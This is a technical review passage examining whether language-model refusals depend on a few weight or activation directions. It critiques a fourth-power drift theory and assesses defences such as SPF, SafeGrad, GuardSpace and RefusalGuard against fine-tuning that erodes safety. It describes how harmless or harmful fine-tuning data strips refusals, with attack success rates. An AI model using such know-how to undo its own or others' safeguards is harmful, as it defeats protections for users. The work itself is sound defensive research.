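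*You Snooze, You Lose* (Arazzi, Kembu and colleagues, 2026) trained pairs of LoRA adapters for professional fields such as medicine and law, one with safety data and one without. The weight difference between the two adapters in one field was almost perpendicular to the differences in other fields. Models can therefore learn similar refusals through different weight changes. However, the adapters were trained on base models that did not refuse, so the result may not apply to an aligned model that already does.

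### Can all these results be true?

The results from Ponkshe and colleagues and from *LSSF* are mostly compatible, because a plane that isn't specific to safety can contain a direction that is. Suppose safety depends on x + y and maths on x − y, where x and y are two weights. Removing both directions from an update stops all learning, as one would expect from the filters of Ponkshe and colleagues. But adding (1, 1) to the weights improves safety and leaves maths unchanged, as in the *LSSF* experiment.

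The answer also depends on how a direction is defined. Yang, Zhang and colleagues report in *AsFT* that weight changes perpendicular to the alignment update quickly damage safety. This can be true even if movement along the top alignment directions also amplifies harm, because a harmful update can be perpendicular to the alignment update when both are flattened into vectors and still share its output pattern. The filter from Ponkshe and colleagues would then keep the entire harmful update.

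Refusal gradients can also lie in a few directions without the total weight update showing it. Suppose alignment training takes 50 steps of equal length in one direction to teach refusals, and 950 in a perpendicular direction to teach helpful answers. The refusal steps then account for only 0.3% of the squared length of the total update, and its leading direction reflects helpfulness, even though the refusal gradients could all point the same way. A subspace built from the total update is therefore a poor test of claims about gradients.

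### What the negative result rules out

Ponkshe and colleagues give good evidence that, contrary to a common assumption, the leading directions of an alignment update do not separate harmful fine-tuning from useful fine-tuning. In the models they tested, filtering a fine-tuning update through these directions mostly changed how much the model learned, and gave no useful way to remove only the harm. This result challenges defences built on the alignment update, such as *SafeLoRA*.

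They measured no gradients, so they don't rule out a concentrated safety gradient. They also don't rule out a narrower subspace of the kind Wei and colleagues found by subtracting utility, or directions that pair particular inputs with particular outputs. They acknowledge that they tested only linear subspaces, in open models. *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization* (2026) accepts that safety and utility are entangled in the original weights, and tries to separate them by representing the weights differently.

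Researchers could test the gradient hypothesis directly by building a subspace from refusal gradients and measuring how much of the gradient for maths, code and translation lies inside it. They could then remove this subspace from fine-tuning updates and compare the loss of utility with the reduction in harm. As a control, they could do the same with a subspace built from short harmless replies.

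## Do the directions stay fixed while the model is trained?

Researchers usually estimate a safety subspace at one point in training, but fine-tuning then moves the weights away from that point. The task's gradient may avoid the sensitive directions at first and later turn towards them, or the sensitive directions may change. Springer and colleagues propose a theory of how the gradient turns, and conclude that fine-tuning on a harmless task can damage refusals even if the first step avoids every sensitive direction.

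### How a harmless gradient can turn

The theory describes gradient flow, an idealised form of training with infinitely small steps. Training time t is roughly the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps. The weights θ start moving with velocity −u, where u is the utility gradient. After a short time they have moved by about −tu, which changes the gradient by about −tHu, where H is the Hessian of the task loss. The velocity is then −u + tHu, and adding it up over time gives

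θ(t) − θ(0) = −tu + ½t²Hu + terms of order t³

If u is perpendicular to the sensitive directions, the first term does no harm. But Hu can point in any direction, so the second term can still move the weights along the sensitive ones.

Suppose a model has two weights, x and y, both starting at 0. Its safety loss is 50y², so refusals depend only on y. Its task loss is −x + 0.2xy. At the start, the gradient of the task loss is (−1, 0), which is perpendicular to the y-axis. But the slope of the task loss along y is 0.2x, so as x grows, training on the task pushes y down. To second order in training time t, the weights follow the path (t, −0.1t²).

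Springer and colleagues call the situation the Alignment Instability Condition. It has three parts:

- **Low-rank sensitivity:** the d largest eigenvalues of the safety Fisher matrix F are each at least λ, and the rest add up to at most a small number ε.
- **Initial orthogonality:** the part of u that lies in the span of the d leading eigenvectors has length at most ε.
- **Curvature coupling:** ‖F^½PHu‖ ≥ γ, where P projects onto that span and F^½ multiplies each eigenvector direction by the square root of its eigenvalue.

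In the example, F has the entry 100 along y and 0 along x, so λ = 100, ε = 0 and γ = 10 × 0.2 = 2.

### The fourth-power law

One theorem bounds the cost of moving. For a weight change Δ, the safety loss rises by at least

½‖F^½PΔ‖² − C‖Δ‖³

where C is a constant. Another theorem bounds the drift. Under the Alignment Instability Condition, ‖F^½PΔ‖ is at least ½γt², minus a term proportional to εt and another of order t³. Substituting the drift into the cost and ignoring the smaller terms gives a rise of at least

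½(½γt²)² = γ²t⁴/8

In the example, the predicted loss is 0.5t⁴, or 0.031 at t = 0.5 and 0.5 at t = 1, so doubling the training time multiplies it by 16. If the task gradient had pointed partly along y from the start, the loss would at first have grown as t², and doubling the time would have multiplied it by only 4. Springer and colleagues use the law to explain why refusals seem to hold for a while and then collapse.

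### Does the proof hold?

The proof in the appendix has a gap, because it includes a cubic error term and then drops it in the same line without an argument. During training ‖Δ‖ grows in proportion to t, so the error term in the lower bound on the rise is of order t³, which is larger than t⁴ when t is small. In the example, if C were 1, the bound would be 0.5t⁴ − t³, which is negative until t = 2 and so doesn't guarantee any rise before then.

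The cubic term is zero if the aligned model is already optimal for safety and u has exactly zero second-order effect on safety (uᵀFu = 0). Springer and colleagues assume the first condition, which makes the safety loss a KL divergence and therefore never negative. Under both conditions, moving a distance t along u changes the loss by a multiple of t³ plus smaller terms, and a nonzero multiple would make the loss negative on one side of the starting point. This argument isn't in the paper, and it fails under the weaker assumption in another of the paper's appendices, which allows the safety loss to fall below its starting value.

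Even with the cubic term gone, the law can fail, because other terms of order t⁴ remain. Suppose the weights at which the model refuses equally well lie along the curve y = −0.1x², so that the safety loss is 50(y + 0.1x²)². At the start, this loss has the same Fisher matrix as before, and all three parts of the condition hold with the same constants. But the training path, y = −0.1t², follows this curve closely, so at t = 1 the safety loss is about 0.00005 instead of the predicted 0.5. If the curve bent the other way, the loss would be four times the prediction.

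An appendix on changing Fisher matrices excludes the curved valley. It allows the sensitive subspace to rotate as the weights move, which subtracts ρt² from the drift bound, and it requires γ > ρ. (Since the bound contains ½γt² − ρt², the requirement should be γ > 2ρ.) In the curved valley, γ and ρ are both 2, so the condition fails. The main text says rotation adds only constant factors and lower-order corrections, but ρt² is of the same order as the drift itself. Whether the law applies to a real model depends on how γ compares with ρ, and Springer and colleagues don't report either constant for any model.

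The law in the main text, λγ²t⁴, also counts the curvature of the safety loss twice, because the formal definition of γ already includes F^½ and therefore a factor of at least √λ. The appendix derives γ²t⁴, which is correct for that definition. In the example, the extra λ would make the prediction a hundred times too large. The mistake probably comes from the introduction, where γ describes plain distance and the factor λ is needed.

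Exact orthogonality is unlikely in practice, and even a small overlap matters early on. If the task gradient in the example had a cosine of 0.05 with the y-axis, it would directly move y further than the bending did until t = 0.5. The fourth-power law could apply only after that point and before the neglected higher-order terms become large, and those terms may become large first.

Four of the paper's eight authors have since restated the theory more cautiously. The original paper calls degradation under the condition structurally inevitable. In a later abstract, Turbal, Metevier and colleagues (2026) call the condition sufficient for degradation and write that curvature "can induce" drift. A paper index lists this abstract under the mismatched title *Greedy Coordinate Diffusion*.

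### What the experiments measured

Springer and colleagues fine-tuned two small models, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B, on seven datasets, with both LoRA and full fine-tuning. Gemini 2.5 Flash then scored their replies to 520 harmful requests from 1 (harmless) to 5:

| Training data | Qwen, full | Qwen, LoRA | Llama, full | Llama, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| Dialogue summaries | 2.15 | 2.07 | 1.77 | 1.10 |
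| 100 random Alpaca instructions | 2.92 | 2.68 | 1.76 | 1.31 |
| 100 random school maths problems | 3.42 | 3.63 | 1.38 | 1.10 |
| 100 selected Alpaca instructions | 3.68 | 3.15 | 3.70 | 1.18 |
| Risky financial advice | 3.78 | 3.94 | 3.82 | 4.71 |
| Bad medical advice | 3.86 | 3.92 | 3.65 | 2.46 |
| Harmful requests with compliant answers | 3.98 | 4.55 | 4.51 | 4.89 |

Other researchers had selected this subset of Alpaca because its gradients resemble those of harmful data. Two of the LoRA runs on Llama left harmfulness unchanged, although the paper states that all fine-tuning increased it.

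To explain the differences, Springer and colleagues computed an Overlap Score for each fine-tuned model. They compressed the total weight update Δ of each matrix with the same random projection they had used for the Fisher matrix, then calculated ΔᵀFΔ, which is the quadratic estimate of the damage to safety up to a factor of ½. In full fine-tuning, the bad-advice datasets scored about as high as the openly harmful one, while the harmless datasets scored much lower. The selected Alpaca examples made Llama almost as harmful as the financial advice did, but their score didn't clearly stand out from those of the harmless datasets. Springer and colleagues suggest that noise from the projection or the variety of the Alpaca data may explain this.

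With LoRA, the score didn't clearly track harmfulness. One proposed explanation is that LoRA adds new dominant directions to the weights. Another is that its restricted updates make curvature more important. The second explanation is unconvincing, because the score uses the whole update after training, which already includes any drift that curvature caused.

The score also depends on the size of the update, Δ. Doubling Δ quadruples the score, and Springer and colleagues don't report how far each dataset moved the weights. Projection noise adds an error of about 0.016 to each cosine, which becomes about 0.00024 once squared. If the true cosine between an update and the safety gradients were 0.005, its square would be only about a tenth of that error, and the score would mostly measure the update's length. Dividing the score by ‖Δ‖² would show whether direction matters. Calculating the score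 requires fine-tuning the model first to get the update, although the paper presents the score as a way to assess risk from the dataset and the Fisher matrix alone.

None of these experiments tests the fourth-power law, because the law describes how the safety loss grows during a run and each run contributes only its final model. Testing it would require saving many early checkpoints, measuring the safety loss at each, and plotting its rise against training time on logarithmic axes. A slope of 4 would support the law, while a slope of 2 would suggest ordinary first-order overlap.

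Guo and colleagues provide indirect evidence that first-order conflict doesn't fully explain the loss of refusal. They selected the 100 Alpaca examples whose gradients least resembled a harmful gradient and fine-tuned three versions of Llama 3.1 on them. The attack success rate still reached 53–55%, compared with 63–83% for random examples. Curvature could explain this, but so could any remaining overlap between the selected examples' gradients and the harmful gradient. Training also took only about 25 steps, which must have been large to raise the attack success rate that much, whereas the theory assumes tiny steps.

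### Direct measurements of drift

The safety Fisher matrix changes during fine-tuning. Guo and colleagues trained a model on 100 harmless examples and found that the largest safety eigenvalue rose by a factor of 11.2 in the last layer's MLP down-projection matrix but fell in the middle layers. For science questions, the last-layer increase was only 1.2-fold. They measured the size of the eigenvalues but not whether the eigenvectors rotated, so the sensitive directions could have stayed the same.

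The rise may also be a result of weaker refusals rather than their cause. In the earlier yes-or-no case, the squared gradient is proportional to (1 − p)², where p is the probability of refusing. If p falls from 0.97 to 0.90, the squared gradient grows by a factor of about 11.

Most direct measurements of rotation concern activations. In the paper on RefusalGuard, Asif and Mohammadi Amiri estimate a cone of refusal directions in the aligned model, estimate it again at later checkpoints, and define drift as 1 minus the average cosine of the principal angles between the two spans. They report this course for standard fine-tuning of Llama 3.1:

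| Checkpoint | Cone drift | Alignment with the original cone | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.91 | 7% |
| 100 | 0.07 | 0.85 | 11% |
| 200 | 0.13 | 0.79 | 17% |
| 400 | 0.19 | 0.73 | 23% |
| 700 | 0.25 | 0.68 | 31% |
| 1,000 | 0.31 | 0.63 | 41% |

Alignment here is the cosine between the activation for a harmful request and its projection onto the original cone. A drift of 0.31 could mean that all directions in the cone have turned by about 46 degrees. If the cone has four directions, the number for which the paper gives coordinates, it could also mean that one has disappeared and the other three have turned by about 23 degrees. Drift was largest in layer 16, compared with 0.21 in layer 8 and 0.22 in layer 24. With the paper's own training penalty, drift reached only 0.11.

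These figures are weak evidence about weights, because the last row of the table is identical to the layer-16 results for ReFT, a method that freezes the model's weights and trains small modules to edit its activations. If the whole table comes from ReFT, the original weights didn't change, and the drift comes entirely from the edits. The rise in ASR grew from 4 points at checkpoint 100 to 34 at checkpoint 1,000, which doesn't look like a slow start followed by a collapse. That is a factor of 8.5, whereas a fourth-power law would multiply the loss by 10,000. This doesn't refute the law, because the law describes the loss early in weight training, not ASR.

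Some of the measured drift is estimation error. The drift at checkpoint 0 is exactly zero because it compares an estimate with itself. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) measures the estimation error by re-estimating refusal directions from resampled data without training the model in between. The cosines between estimates stayed above 0.9 in Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2, but fell to 0.7–0.8 in the early and middle layers of post-trained Qwen3-8B. A cosine of 0.93 corresponds to a drift of 0.07, so the change at checkpoint 100 could be estimation error. The final drift of 0.31 is probably real, although a cone of several directions is harder to estimate than a single direction.

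Other studies find rotation too. *Anchoring Refusal Direction* (2025) reports gradual drift in three models during instruction tuning, with the largest shift early in training. *Safety Direction Adapter* compares public fine-tuned models with their originals and reports cosines between their directions from 0.18 to 1.00 in a Llama family and from 0.71 to 0.98 in a Qwen family. But rotation was only weakly related to the overall decline in test scores, and some models' scores fell considerably even though their cosine was near 1.

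Training can weaken a refusal direction's influence without moving the direction, or turn it without making it less effective, so *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (2026) measures the direction's length and rotation separately from its causal effect on refusals. The paper measures that effect by removing each checkpoint's own direction from the activations and recording the relative fall in refusals. If refusals fell from 80% to 8%, the score would be 0.9, however far the direction had turned.

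Guo and colleagues' results are consistent with the refusal signal losing influence. After harmless fine-tuning, the signal for refusal words still rose through the layers of Llama 3.1, but the signal for compliance rose earlier and ended higher. Copying the aligned model's final-layer activation into the fine-tuned model restored 97% of the preference for refusing. That figure is less informative than it looks, because the model does almost no further processing between the final layer and the output.

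### Does the LSSF subspace stay stable?

The abstract of *LSSF* describes its safety subspace, which comes from a model's outputs on refusals, as stable during fine-tuning. The paper infers this from successful repairs. A safety component computed from the original model restored refusal rates to 93–100% after several kinds of fine-tuning, and the method worked in Qwen models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters. The paper doesn't compare the subspace before and after training, so its claim of stability may not contradict the measurements of drift.

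The results show that the original directions remain useful, but not that they stay fixed. *LSSF* lets the developer increase the strength of the repair, so a repair can succeed even if the subspace has rotated, because a larger step makes up for the less accurate direction. One could test for rotation by recomputing the subspace in each fine-tuned model and comparing its overlap with the original subspace to the overlap between two estimates from the same model.

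### What re-estimating the directions can correct

Springer and colleagues argue that gradient projection protects safety only temporarily unless developers keep updating the protected subspace, but their drift theorem covers ordinary training without projection. If a developer removes the sensitive component from every update, the weights never move along any direction in the original subspace, whatever the curvature of the task loss. In the two-weight example with the straight valley, y stays at 0 and refusals are unaffected.

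A fixed projection fails when the valley of safe weights is curved. In the example where the valley follows y = −0.1x², holding y at 0 moves the model out of the valley. The safety loss at x = 1 is then 0.5, compared with about 0.00005 without the projection, so the projection causes nearly all of the loss.

Re-estimating the sensitive direction at every step lets the path follow the curve, but each step along the valley's current slope still misses the floor slightly. With ten steps of 0.1 in x, the misses add up to 0.01 and the final safety loss is 0.005. With a hundred steps of 0.01, the final safety loss is 0.00005. Large training steps therefore weaken the protection even if every estimate is perfect.

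Re-estimating the directions more often doesn't make each estimate more accurate. If an estimate from one refusal leaves about two thirds of the harm in an update, using a fresh refusal at every step still leaves about two thirds. The safety gradient also vanishes where refusals are already as likely as they can be. Finding the sensitive directions there requires the Fisher matrix, which takes much more computation. Projection only blocks further movement, so undoing earlier damage requires training on refusals.

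Re-estimating the directions during training can also make the protected directions drift with the model. To avoid this, Asif and Mohammadi Amiri estimate their refusal cone once, in the aligned model, and keep it fixed. Even after a model has stopped refusing, the difference between its average activations still gives a direction, but protecting that direction wouldn't bring the refusals back.

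## Does protecting these directions keep a fine-tuned model safe?

If refusals depend on a few directions in the weights, blocking changes along only those directions during fine-tuning should preserve refusals with little loss in task performance. Several teams have built defences on this idea, and most report large gains in safety. These gains are weaker evidence for the hypothesis than they seem, because many of the defences also add safety training or keep the weights close to their starting point, and either could preserve refusals even if refusals didn't depend on a few directions.

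### Safety-preserving fine-tuning

Zhang and colleagues propose safety-preserving fine-tuning (SPF) in *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs*. It adds four operations to each training step:

1. Compute the safety gradient for one example, a harmful request paired with a refusal.
2. Take the SVD of that gradient and keep the k largest components as the safety subspace.
3. Check whether the inner product of the safety gradient and the task gradient is negative.
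4. If it is, subtract the part of the task gradient that lies in the safety subspace. Otherwise, leave the task gradient alone.

For example, suppose the safety gradient of a weight matrix has two nonzero singular values, 3 and 1. If we use the two rank-one pieces as the first two axes and a perpendicular direction as the third, the safety gradient is s = (3, 1, 0). Let the task gradient be u = (−1, 1, 2). Their inner product is −2, so to first order, a plain step of size η raises the safety loss by 2η and lowers the task loss by 6η. With k = 2, SPF removes the first two components of the task gradient, leaving (0, 0, 2). To first order, the step then lowers the task loss by 4η and doesn't change the safety loss.

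Removing only the part of u along s would leave (−0.4, 1.2, 2), which is also perpendicular to s and lowers the task loss more, by 5.6η. SPF lowers it less because its larger subspace also takes out the second component, which was helping refusals. In return, SPF protects any other refusal whose gradient lies in the same plane, such as (3, −1, 0). But one example can't show whether the gradients of other refusals lie in that plane.

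The sign test can also miss harm. If the task gradient is (1, −2, 2), its inner product with s is 3 − 2 = +1, so SPF finds no conflict and changes nothing. The step lowers the loss on this refusal by η overall, but only because a 3η decrease along the first component outweighs a 2η increase along the second. The loss on a refusal with the gradient (0, 1, 0) would rise by 2η. Testing each component separately would catch this and remove only the −2. The task loss would still fall, by 5η instead of 9η.

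Zhang and colleagues state that SPF bounds the drift in safety and guarantees convergence on the task. The abstract gives neither bound, but a standard argument gives one possible bound on the drift. If the curvature of the safety loss is at most ℓ and the learning rate is η, a step along an update u perpendicular to the true safety gradient raises the safety loss by at most ½ℓη²‖u‖². Over T steps with task gradients no longer than G, the total rise is at most ½ℓη²TG². Halving the learning rate and doubling the number of steps therefore halves this bound on the drift from curvature.

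This argument holds only for the true safety gradient. If the gradient is estimated from one refusal, part of the first-order harm remains. That harm grows with ηT, so smaller steps don't reduce it when ηT is fixed.

Convergence doesn't guarantee a low task loss either. Suppose the task loss is ½(x − 1)² + ½(y − 1)², training starts at (0, 0), and any increase in y harms refusals. If the defence blocks changes in y, training converges to (1, 0), where half of the original loss remains. To guarantee a low task loss, we would have to assume that the task doesn't need the blocked directions.

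According to the abstract, SPF maintains task performance and recovers nearly all of the model's original safety, even after adversarial fine-tuning. It also resists long fine-tuning and jailbreaks. The abstract gives no scores and mentions no control subspace.

### SafeGrad: projection plus safety training

Yi and colleagues give full results for SafeGrad, a simpler method. At each step, it computes one gradient on the user's data and another on a batch from a set of 100 safety examples. If the two conflict, it removes the part of the user's gradient that lies along the safety gradient. The safety gradient is a single direction, so the method needs no SVD. It then adds the safety gradient, multiplied by a weight ρ that is normally 1.

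In one test, Gemma-3-4B was fine-tuned to classify film reviews, with harmful answers making up 5% to 25% of the data. A classifier then judged the model's replies to 1,000 harmful requests. On average, it flagged 4.0% of replies as unsafe with SafeGrad and 49.4% with plain fine-tuning. Accuracy on the reviews was 93.7% with SafeGrad and 94.3% with plain fine-tuning. In the same kind of test, SafeGrad reduced the harmful score from 53.1% to 2.9% in Llama 3 and from 45.5% to 5.8% in Qwen 2.5.

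Some of this benefit must come from the added safety training. The comparisons at 20% harmful data help to estimate how much:

| Method | Weight of safety data relative to user data | Projection | Harmful score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 0 | No | 54.1% | 94.4% |
| SafeInstr | About 0.1 | No | 32.7% | 93.8% |
| SafeGrad with refusal loss | 1 | Yes | 11.7% | 93.7% |
| SafeGrad with KL loss | 1 | Yes | 4.4% | 93.5% |

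SafeInstr mixes the 100 safety examples into the user's 1,000. Projection may not explain the drop from 32.7% to 11.7%, because SafeGrad also gives the safety data about ten times as much weight. If its safety batches contain ten examples, like its user batches, SafeGrad goes through the safety set about 100 times during training, compared with ten times for SafeInstr. Zhang and colleagues restored refusals in damaged models with ten steps on a single example, so the extra safety training could have a large effect.

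More safety training doesn't always help, though. Lisa, a method that alternates between safety data and user data, still had a harmful score of 43.3% in this test.

Yi and colleagues don't report the two runs that would separate the effects, one adding the safety gradient at full weight without projecting and the other projecting without adding anything (ρ = 0). They did vary ρ from 0.5 to 100, which changed the harmful score only from 4.4% to 3.4% and lowered accuracy from 93.9% to 92.8%. Even 0.5 is about five times the weight SafeInstr uses.

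The algebra suggests that projection may contribute little while the safety gradient is long. Removing the part of u along s means adding a multiple of s:

u − (s · u / ‖s‖²)s = u + cs, where c = −cos(s, u) × ‖u‖/‖s‖

The full SafeGrad gradient is therefore u + (ρ + c)s, which is ordinary safety training with a safety weight that increases when the two gradients conflict. Yi and colleagues measured a cosine of −0.05 between them at 25% harmful data. If the gradients are equally long, c is 0.05, a twentieth of the default ρ.

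Projection matters more once the safety gradient has become short, because it lets that gradient keep shrinking. Without projection, the safety gradient s would stop shrinking when the added safety training only just offset the conflict with the user gradient u, at a length of −cos(s, u) × ‖u‖/ρ. That length is 0.1 when the cosine is −0.05, the user gradient has length 2 and ρ = 1.

The choice of safety loss also has a large effect. Ten safety examples were not enough to protect the model with the ordinary refusal loss. With 10% harmful data, the harmful score was 31.5% with that loss and 4.6% with the KL loss, compared with 51.0% for plain fine-tuning.

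This doesn't directly test SPF's use of one example, because SafeGrad also trains on its safety examples. It would train on each of the ten about a thousand times, and once the model has memorised them, their gradients may contain little information about other refusals.

The KL loss may also help by keeping the model close to its original state. When Yi and colleagues fine-tuned on school mathematics, SafeGrad reached an average accuracy of 66.2%, compared with 60.0% for plain fine-tuning. This improvement might come from staying closer to the original model, which was already good at mathematics. Projection doesn't readily explain the gain, because to first order it can only slow progress on the training data.

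The optimiser can also undo the projection. Yi and colleagues use AdamW, a version of Adam. In the earlier two-weight example, the safety gradient was (4, 3) and the projected task gradient was (−1.56, 2.08). Adam's first step uses only the sign of each gradient component, so with learning rate η it moves the weights by η(1, −1) and raises the safety loss by η(4 − 3) = η. SafeGrad's added safety gradient may compensate for this, but a method that relies on projection alone should project the optimiser's final update instead of the gradient.

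SafeGrad's results are for user data that contains harmful answers. On purely harmless data, Yi and colleagues found a cosine of +0.02, so the projection would not be applied on average. They report no defence results for that case.

### Blocking the inputs that harmful requests use

*A Guardrail for Safety Preservation* (ICLR 2026) introduced GuardSpace, which runs harmful prompts through the aligned model and records the inputs to each weight matrix. It then multiplies the LoRA update BA by a matrix P that removes the directions those inputs occupy. For a recorded input x, Px = 0, so BAPx = 0 no matter what the adapter learns. GuardSpace doesn't train on refusals or compute safety gradients.

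For example, if the harmful prompts produced only the inputs (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), the adapter could respond only to the third coordinate. Training therefore doesn't change how the model processes the recorded prompts, whatever the step size or optimiser, and the model begins its reply to them with the same probabilities. This may be enough to preserve its refusals, since they depend heavily on their first few tokens. The same isn't guaranteed for a new harmful request, because its inputs may lie partly outside the blocked directions.

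The team fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on three tasks with 10% harmful data. With the directions protected, the average harmful score was 2.4%, the same as for the original model, compared with 40.5% for ordinary LoRA. Task accuracy was 69.8%, slightly higher than LoRA's 67.5%. After fine-tuning on entirely harmless mathematics, the harmful score was 2.8%, compared with 8.8% for LoRA.

GuardSpace also starts its adapters from the 128 components of the weights that matter least for the harmful prompts. The ablation in *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation* shows that this starting point contributes little to safety. After fine-tuning on mathematics with 10% harmful data, the harmful score was 3.6% with both the starting point and the projector, 5.2% without the starting point, and 52.0% without the projector. LoRA scored 56.0%. Because GuardSpace adds no safety training, these results are better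 evidence than SafeGrad's that blocking directions can preserve refusals.

However, it isn't clear that GuardSpace blocks only a few directions. It builds the projector from 520 prompts. If each had just eight tokens, they would give 4,160 input vectors, which could span all 4,096 input dimensions of most of Llama 2's matrices and leave the adapter nothing to learn from. The method must therefore treat small eigenvalues as zero or use fewer vectors, but the main text doesn't give a cutoff or the number of directions the method blocks.

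The harmful score also depended on the number of prompts. It was 24.8% with 120 prompts and fell to between 4% and 6% only with more than about 220. The source of the prompts mattered much less, since three collections and a mixture of them gave similar results.

### Anchoring weights and activations

AsFT, from AAAI 2026, seems to do the opposite of SPF, which blocks movement along safety directions. Yang and colleagues take the difference between the weights of an aligned model and an unaligned one, and penalise updates perpendicular to it. The two approaches are compatible if the safe weights form a valley, with the alignment update running along it and the safety gradients pointing across it.

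Yang and colleagues report up to 7.60% less harmful behaviour and a 3.44% improvement in task performance. But if each 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has one alignment direction, the penalty applies to all but one of the matrix's 16.8 million dimensions, which is almost the same as penalising the size of the whole update. Repeating the experiment with a random direction would show whether the alignment direction itself makes a difference.

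RefusalGuard protects activations instead of weights. Asif and Mohammadi Amiri fine-tune with ReFT, the activation-editing method, and penalise the part of each edit that lies in a refusal subspace. After training on ten harmful examples, Llama 3.1 had an attack success rate of 0.9% to 2.0% across three benchmarks, compared with 69% to 75% with LoRA.

RefusalGuard looks much less effective on another measure in the same table, the share of replies that received the highest, or nearly the highest, harmfulness rating. This share was 21% to 33% for RefusalGuard, compared with 66% to 69% for LoRA. On one benchmark, RefusalGuard's ASR was 2%, but 33% of its replies were rated this harmful. RepBend, a rival method, had a higher ASR on that benchmark (10.5%) but a smaller share of these very harmful replies (26.5%). Asif and Mohammadi Amiri don't explain the discrepancy, so the true improvement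 could be much smaller than the ASR suggests.

The Llama model was also less accurate after RefusalGuard than after LoRA, scoring 67% rather than 76% in mathematics and 6.5 points lower on two other tests. The two methods differ in both the type of fine-tuning and the penalty, so comparing them doesn't isolate the penalty's effect. In the team's separate drift measurements, activation editing without the penalty ended with an ASR of 41%, so the penalty probably helps. But those measurements don't show whether the penalty has to act specifically on refusal directions.

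Safety Direction Adapter repairs a model after fine-tuning. Han and Takahashi find a direction v in the aligned model's activations by subtracting the average for harmless prompts from the average for harmful ones. They then add λvvᵀW to selected weight matrices W, which increases the part of their output that lies along v. With λ = 0.2, an output component of 5 along v becomes 6.

They also built directions without the contrast, by averaging the activations for all prompts. These directions serve as a partial control. The table shows the average gain in safety, in points out of 100, for fine-tuned models with one to two billion parameters:

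| Direction | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Same for all layers, with contrast | +9.1 | +12.2 |
| Same for all layers, without contrast | +2.0 | +5.5 |
| Separate for each layer, with contrast | +8.5 | +3.5 |
| Separate for each layer, without contrast | −2.4 | +5.7 |

In Llama, the contrast between harmful and harmless prompts accounts for most of the gain. In Qwen, the separate directions improved safety more without the contrast than with it. The other Qwen comparison is uneven because Han and Takahashi had to halve the strength of the no-contrast patch after the model's output collapsed.

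The patch also doesn't help every model, and it has side effects. With the separate contrast directions, three of the eight fine-tuned Llama models got worse on the average of their scores for safety, cyber misuse, excessive refusal and general ability. In a 27-billion-parameter Qwen family, safety rose by 5.6 points, but the score for avoiding excessive refusal fell by 7.6. The measurements are also noisy, since three AI judges scored the replies by majority vote and using only one of them could turn a measured gain in safety into a loss.

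The methods differ in what they protect and in how their designers tested them, so the results below don't form a ranking:

| Method | Source of the directions | Data needed to find them | Main result in its own tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPF | Safety gradient | One refusal per step | Recovers nearly all original safety |
| SafeGrad | Safety gradient | 100 safety examples | Harmful score 4.0%, against 49.4% |
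| GuardSpace | Inputs from harmful prompts | 520 prompts for each of two steps | Harmful score 2.4%, against 40.5% |
| AsFT | Difference between two models' weights | An aligned and an unaligned model | Up to 7.60% less harmful behaviour |
| RefusalGuard | Refusal cone in activations | Prompts run through the aligned model | ASR 0.9–2.0%, against 69–75% |
| Safety Direction Adapter | Difference between average activations | About 4,000 harmful and 2,400 harmless prompts | Safety up 8.5 points in small Llama models |

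### Would another subspace work as well?

Turning a defence off shows whether it helps, but not whether the benefit depends on the safety directions. Any projection also shrinks the update, and gentler training can protect refusals without a subspace, as Kwak and colleagues found when they chose better training settings. A more informative control would keep the projection but replace the safety subspace with another of the same dimension.

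Among the studies here, only Ponkshe and colleagues compared safety subspaces with random ones when filtering fine-tuning updates. Their filter lowered mathematical skill along with harmfulness, and they conclude that defences based on subspaces face "fundamental limitations". But their directions came from weight updates, and they filtered each update once after training. SPF uses gradients and filters every step, so it could still work.

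Yi and colleagues did not run a control with random directions for SafeGrad. The GuardSpace ablation removes the projector instead of replacing it with a random one, and the main RefusalGuard comparisons are with other training methods. Han and Takahashi find directions in six ways, none of them random, although the directions they find without the contrast come close to a control.

Protecting a few directions may not be enough to keep a fine-tuned model safe. *Safety Anchor* (2026) reports that training undid safety in every trial, even when it was confined to randomly chosen rank-one subspaces.

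A random subspace is an easy control to beat because blocking it removes so little of the update. A second control should therefore scale the unprojected update down to the same length as the projected one. If the safety projection removes 30% of the update's squared length, the control multiplies the whole update by 0.84, which shrinks every direction equally.

A third control would use a subspace built from ordinary tasks, with as many directions as the safety subspace, and remove the components along those directions from fine-tuning updates. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* already describes how to build such a subspace by computing gradients on several sets of general-ability data, finding perpendicular directions that span them, and updating these directions every few steps.

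The comparison must be at equal task performance, because protecting a subspace that stops the model from learning will also preserve its refusals. If protecting the safety subspace left the model safer than all three controls, with no more refusals of harmless requests, its directions would explain the difference. The test should also include entirely harmless training data, since a defence against harmful answers may only be stopping the model from learning those answers.
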